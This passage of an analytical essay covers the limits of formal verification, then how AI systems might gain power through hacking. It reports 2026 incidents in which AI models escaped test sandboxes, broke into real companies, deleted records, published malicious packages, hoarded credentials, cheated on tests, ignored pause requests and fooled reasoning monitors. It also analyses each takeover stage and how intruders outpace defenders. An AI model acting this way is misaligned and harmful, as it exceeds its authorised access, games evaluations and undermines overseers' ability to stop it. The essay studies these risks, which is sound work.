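The description of the hardware can also be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared theirs with a software emulator and two real processor designs in 77 tests, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, they had assumed that the disk handled requests in order, but the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They corrected the model and repaired the proof. The proof had also exposed a bug in the official description of RISC-V, the processor family xv6 runs on. Such tests can reveal errors in a model but can't show that none remain. Most models also leave out side channels. Even seL4's proof that programs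 cannot read one another's secrets does not cover leaks through the processor's cache.

The proof checker is itself a program that can have flaws. On July 25, 2026, somebody published an apparent Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, is false, and Lean's checker accepted it. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, explains that the file exploited a missing check on data types, which let users prove anything, including 0 = 1. De Moura submitted a fix the day a researcher identified the bug, and said that this was "going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting such bugs. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected.

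Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the false proof. Earlier in the year, de Moura had recommended such independent checkers as a safeguard. They help, but two checkers can have the same weakness, just as two teams of bug hunters can miss the same flaws.

The bug casts little doubt on existing proofs, because exploiting it took an engineered definition that an honest author would be very unlikely to write by accident. The bug matters more when an attacker supplies the proof, or when developers reward an AI for any proof the checker accepts. Rechecking old proofs with a repaired checker takes little effort, so the damage from each such bug should be temporary.

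### Simpler inputs and unintended machines

Two theoretical ideas suggest how to design software so that there is less to prove or a failure does less harm. Len Sassaman and colleagues, in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2013), point out that a program's valid inputs form a language, which the program must recognize before it can safely act on an input. How hard this is depends on the language. A checker with a small fixed memory can recognize dates written like 2026-12-05. Nested brackets need a checker that also keeps a stack of the brackets still open. If the input can contain arbitrary programs, whether it is harmless is undecidable.

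They recommend making input formats as simple as possible and checking the whole input before acting on any of it. The Heartbleed server would then have rejected a message whose stated length did not match its contents, and lean-zip would have rejected the 156-byte archive.

Simple formats also help two programs agree on what a message means. In 2009 researchers showed that some certificate authorities and browsers read the same name differently if it contained a zero byte. The authority read the whole name, which belonged to the attacker, while the browser stopped at the zero byte and read only the name of a bank. An algorithm can decide whether two checkers accept exactly the same inputs if each reads from left to right, never has to guess and uses no memory beyond a stack. Such checkers recognize the deterministic context-free languages. No algorithm can do this for all context-free languages.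 Spring infers that programs can be combined securely only if the messages between them stay within the deterministic class.

That claim is too strong. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs, and likewise two teams can prove that their particular parsers agree even if the format is complicated. The recommendation to use simple formats is still sensible because they make such proofs much shorter. But simple formats don't protect against a valid message that the program handles wrongly, and formats such as PDF are hard to simplify because billions of existing files use them.

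Thomas Dullien's *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* (2017) describes how attackers exploit flaws. A programmer intends the computer to behave like a particular machine with certain allowed states. A flaw can put the computer into a state that corresponds to none of them. The code keeps running, but it was not written for that state, so the attacker's inputs now act as instructions for an unintended machine. Dullien defines an exploit as a program that runs on this machine and breaks a security rule. On this definition, how dangerous a flaw is depends on what the unintended machine can do.

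Dullien's example is a program that stores secrets, each with a password, and releases a secret only to someone who supplies its password. The attacker can flip one bit of the program's memory, at a place and time of their choosing. In one version of the program, each entry contains the memory address of the next. Flipping a bit in an address makes the program look for an entry in the wrong place, where it may find numbers the attacker has stored and treat them as passwords or further addresses. The attacker can use this to build an exploit.

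The other version keeps its entries in one plain table and goes through it from start to finish. A flipped bit can change a password or a secret, but the result is still an ordinary table of passwords and secrets, so the attacker has no unintended machine to program. Dullien proves that the attacker gains no real advantage over guessing passwords. The program stays secure despite a kind of hardware failure that most correctness proofs assume cannot happen. But the proof covers only one small program and a single flipped bit, and nobody has shown that the approach works for something as complicated as a browser.

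### The unproved code already in use

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) still describes verified software as the exception. De Moura proposes starting with components that many other programs depend on, such as cryptography, compression, databases and parsers. Each would need only one proof, which all its users could rely on.

Proving everything else would take far more work. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code, roughly 6,000 times as many as xv6. If the human work grew in proportion, proving all of it would take more than 3,000 person-years. Any one machine uses only part of that code, and better models should reduce the work per line. But the parts of a large kernel interact in more ways, so the work could grow faster than the code, and nobody has a complete specification of what Linux is supposed to do.

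A proved replacement also has to be installed on the machines that need it. The hospitals and factories that take months to install a patch would probably take longer to replace a whole component, especially if older equipment relied on quirks the new version removed.

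## From breaking into computers to holding power

During security tests in 2026, AI models broke into the computers of companies that had no part in the tests. The break-ins show how far AI systems can already get toward gaining power through hacking, and give some idea of what would stop one that tried to go further.

### The break-ins of 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that Anthropic found in its own tests. In these exercises, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional one, copied user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.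 Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. An internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

The same contractor, Irregular, ran the tests in which models from Google and Meta reached the internet. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems and, according to Google, stopped each time it identified the company as real. In *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, Ortutay (2026) quotes Meta as saying its model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service.

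These were not attempts to seize power. Anthropic found that its models kept working on the assigned exercise, never coordinated with other agents and never hid what they did. But Anthropic was judging its own models, and it has already changed its explanation of the attacks once. In July it thought the models had attacked real companies because they believed everything was simulated. By September it thought they had explained away good evidence that the companies were real so they could continue. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, is investigating independently.

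OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more serious case. In July, during a test at OpenAI, the company's models escaped isolation by exploiting previously unknown flaws, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Many copies of the model, which were supposed to work separately, left messages for one another in a shared software service. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group. That is closer to seeking power than anything in Anthropic's cases, although the group was still mainly trying to pass the test.

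The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Some may have no known solution. So the agents ran into problems too hard for them, much as we would expect from the hardness argument, but they responded by looking for the answers on other people's computers.

### Entry

To gain power by hacking, an AI would have to break into some machines, extend its access to more valuable ones, keep that access while defenders tried to remove it, and use it to get money, computing power or control of physical equipment. Bostrom's idea of hacking as a "superpower" requires all four steps, and each could in principle involve an intractable problem.

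To break into a machine, an intruder needs a password or an input that the machine wrongly accepts. Finding one can be very hard if the target is a particular well-protected machine, but it is much easier if any machine will do. Only one of many attempts then has to succeed, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of targets.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one. In the report's three incidents, the models relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and used no complex vulnerabilities. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Gemini entered one system by guessing and two others with credentials left in a public repository.

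Criminals are automating the same kind of work. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, apparently after money, who broke into one organization's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and solved technical problems without an operator. These incidents show that attackers often get in without discovering a vulnerability, though there are too few of them to establish what share of all intrusions start with a stolen or guessed password.

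Scanning thousands of companies helps an intruder less if they need to break into one particular bank or power company. But a large organization has thousands of machines and accounts of its own, and the intruder can look for the weakest.

### Known flaws and the race to patch

Attackers can also break in through known flaws. They can compare the patched version of a program with the old one, which leaves them a few lines to study instead of a few million. They still have to turn the flaw into a working exploit, which used to take an expert days or weeks.

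AI has made this step much faster. Anthropic reports that in a test on flaws Mozilla had already patched in Firefox, Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, compared with twice for an earlier model. Laurente-Ticong's *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google found an AI tool built to analyze security patches and generate exploits from them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had found several new flaws, but they also turned to published ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they identified a recently disclosed Linux vulnerability in a machine underneath their test environment.

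How much this speed matters depends on how quickly people install patches. Suppose half of the remaining unpatched machines receive the patch every 30 days. An attacker who needs 90 days to write an exploit will find 12.5% of the machines still vulnerable. One who writes the same exploit in a day will find 98% still vulnerable, nearly eight times as many.

There are also more patches to work from. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) cites Google's count of newly disclosed vulnerabilities, which rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The number Google rated high-risk rose from 131 to 350.

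### Wider access

An intruder often starts with an ordinary user's account, which can do little, but some flaws let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. In October 2026, OpenAI searched for such flaws in the latest Linux kernel, using a model it had not yet released.

*OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes the steps. One group of agents selected the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the kernel. A second group read that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each one and succeeded with 1,724 in 30 hours. The last group wrote exploits for the most promising flaws and tested them on machines with the usual protections switched on. The run produced working exploits for 948 distinct flaws and cost $1.2 million. In a sample of 166 exploits, the agents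 used ten techniques that were new to OpenAI's researchers and the outside experts they consulted.

In an earlier run, 20 of 200 supposedly successful exploits had gained control through an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. OpenAI had to tighten its rules because it wanted to document and repair each flaw, but the unassigned flaws would have served an intruder just as well.

These exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine or can run programs there. They also work on only one machine at a time. To cross a company's network, an intruder has to find a chain of machines and credentials, each of which gives access to the next. If the intruder has a map of these links, a program can easily find a chain. It marks every machine reachable in one step, then every machine reachable from those, and so on, without having to examine any link twice.

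Finding the *best* plan can be hard. Suppose the intruder wants data from 20 databases, and each employee's account opens several of them. Choosing the fewest accounts that together open all 20 is an instance of set cover, an NP-hard problem. The intruder can still do reasonably well by always stealing the account that opens the most databases not yet covered. If five accounts would be enough, at every point some account opens at least a fifth of the remaining databases. The intruder therefore has at least four databases after one account, eight after two and eleven after three, and needs at most ten accounts to open them all. If each theft carries a 2% risk of discovery, the five-account plan goes unnoticed about 90% of the time, and the simple method at least about 82% of the time.

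Real intruders have to discover the links as they go, but this slowed the agents at Hugging Face very little. On July 10 one of them found user credentials exposed on the internet. By July 12 the agents had administrator-level or similar access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. According to Axios, they ran their own code on 41 production servers. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

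### Keeping access

Defenders who discover an intruder change passwords, repair flaws and rebuild machines. The intruder is then playing a game in which each side sees only part of the position. Finding a strategy that is guaranteed to win such a game is generally even harder than solving chess on boards of any size, but as in chess, the intruder only has to play better than the defenders. The defenders also face an undecidable problem, since no algorithm can recognize every malicious program.

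They don't need one, because they can erase a machine and reinstall everything from a clean copy without working out what was wrong with it. OpenAI did roughly this on a small scale. After heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage on July 4, its security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the shared service, which happened to delete the agents' messages. By July 8 the agents had found another way to reach the internet and had set up a new message board. The cleanup failed because the security team did not know what the agents had been using the service for, although another team had seen some of that activity in late May.

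Whether an intruder can hold on depends largely on how fast the intruder captures machines and how fast defenders remove them. Suppose defenders remove each compromised machine after 20 days on average, and the intruder uses each one to capture another every ten days. Each machine then leads to two more before it is removed, so the total grows. If the defenders cut the average to five days, each machine leads to only half a new one on average, and the intrusion dies out. In practice, one discovery often exposes many compromised machines at once, which favors the defenders. Better algorithms help both sides improve their rates, but neither side needs an exact solution to a hard problem.

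In the 2026 incidents, defenders acted quickly once they knew what was happening. The software repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour. During testing at the UK's AI Security Institute that summer, agents acted against real people and organizations, and the institute contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, Ortutay reports. Detection can take much longer. At OpenAI, agents were working inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11, but OpenAI's own alert came on July 19. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses, in which software reads the models' written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. But when Anthropic tried such a monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor also wrongly treated everything as simulated because of the model's written claims.

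### Turning access into resources

Mythos 5 found it harder to pay for what it needed than to break in. To upload its package, it needed an account with the repository, which required an email address, and the email services it tried required a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number, but failed. It eventually found a free email provider that the repository had not blocked. The model settled on its plan within the first 70 of its 1,881 actions but did not publish the package until about action 1,400, and the routine sign-up procedure was its main obstacle for most of the time in between.

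Criminals do make money from break-ins, so one model's failure in one run proves little about how hard this is in general. But someone who steals a large sum also has to receive and spend it while banks freeze accounts and reverse payments. More computation may help a thief plan for this, but it cannot make a bank release a frozen account.

Someone who steals computing power still has to divide the work among the machines. Assigning jobs of different lengths so that the last one finishes as early as possible is NP-hard, but again a simple rule is good enough: each job goes to whichever machine becomes free first. With identical machines, this always takes less than twice as long as the best possible schedule.

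The agents at OpenAI did pool computing power from separate test runs, and OpenAI thinks this made them considerably more capable. But they ran on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could stop the runs. To survive that, an AI would need a copy of itself on hardware that its developers do not control. A large model needs many specialized chips, and their owners are likely to notice when someone else is using them. Anthropic reports that none of its models tried to copy itself out of the test environment.

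Running physical equipment can take little computation. For example, simple controllers have long kept the water level in tanks steady. An intruder mostly lacks information about the particular plant, such as what each valve does and which safety devices work without software. Causing an outage takes less of this knowledge than running the plant. An intruder who wanted the plant's output would also need its workers to keep coming in, or machines that could replace them.

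### Whether hardness returns later

A defender of the hardness argument can accept that the early stages are easy and still expect intractable problems later, when the intruder has to plan far ahead against many opponents. There are four reasons to expect these later problems.

Defenders adapt, so a plan that worked yesterday may fail today. Hugging Face fought the intrusion with an AI model running on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). OpenAI's Linux run wrote a patch for every flaw it exploited. An intruder therefore can't calculate every move in advance, but can plan a few steps, see what happens and plan again, as the agents did after OpenAI rebuilt its service. Human defenders are often slower than intruders. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announces a program to help open-source projects,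 notes that many maintainers must sort through more reports with the same limited time and resources. Adaptation is a serious obstacle to intruders, but its strength depends on how fast defenders work.

Defenders can also disconnect or switch off their systems. This is probably the best of the four points, because no amount of intelligence lets a program run on a computer without power. If defenders have a map of their network, a fast algorithm can find the smallest set of connections to cut to separate the intruder from the important machines. But they may not have such a map, and they have to know about the intrusion first, which Anthropic's two victims did not. They also have to manage without whatever they shut off. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began to suspect a problem, but a hospital cannot easily do without its computers for a week. Disconnection would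 also be much less effective against an AI with copies in many places.

The third reason is that long plans depend on people, who are hard to predict, and errors in forecasting what they will do grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, information that is a thousand times more precise extends the useful forecast by only ten days, because $2^{10}$ is about a thousand. This resembles an intractable problem, but the scarce resource is information rather than computing power. An intruder can partly avoid the need for long forecasts by reacting to what people do and approaching many of them. In one of the UK institute's tests, an agent invented online identities to pressure a person to approve malicious code, which takes some idea of how people respond but no detailed model of one person's mind.

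The agents at OpenAI were not very good at predicting even one another. They interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A takeover plan that relied on thousands of such agents would run into trouble from the agents themselves as well as from people.

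Finally, access to a company's computers does not give an intruder control of the company. An administrator's password lets the intruder read, change or delete what is on the machines, but it does not make employees follow orders or stop the owners from replacing the machines or calling the police. An intruder can sometimes get results by threatening to destroy or publish data, but a threat reveals the intrusion and gives the victim a reason to act. Going from access to control is the largest step in the route, and the 2026 incidents provide almost no evidence about whether an AI could do it. Nobody has identified a computational problem that the AI would have to solve exactly to take this step. The step would also be smaller for an AI that people had already put in charge of important systems, since it would start with much of the access and some of the authority.

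### What a perfect solver would change

Imagining an intruder with a device that solves any NP problem instantly is one way to decide what kind of obstacle this is. The device would help a great deal at the start, by finding an input that triggers a flaw, if a reasonably short one existed, and by revealing the secret keys behind nearly all the ciphers and digital signatures in use. The intruder could then break into machines that obey only signed commands, which resist most intruders today. Cryptography is thus the only part of the route where intractable computation clearly stands in the way, and it does so only when an intruder can't bypass it.

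The device would do much less for the later stages. The intruder could not use it to learn which engineer was about to look at the logs, or how a government would respond to a blackout. It also would not supply chips, electricity or people willing to cooperate.

The Hugging Face incident contains a small example of this difference. Most of the agents had obtained the right answers by cheating well before the intrusion ended. They kept going for days because they had read that the test also checked *how* a model had found the answer, and they wanted material that would satisfy that check. The extra work could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents had plenty of computing power but did not know this about how they were being tested.

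The obstacles after a break-in are therefore mostly time, information, resources and opposition. They may well stop an AI, and so far no AI is known to have overcome them. But they are less permanent than a mathematical barrier. If attackers get faster and defenders do not, the defenders' head start shrinks, but a problem that takes $2^{128}$ steps by a given method still takes that many.
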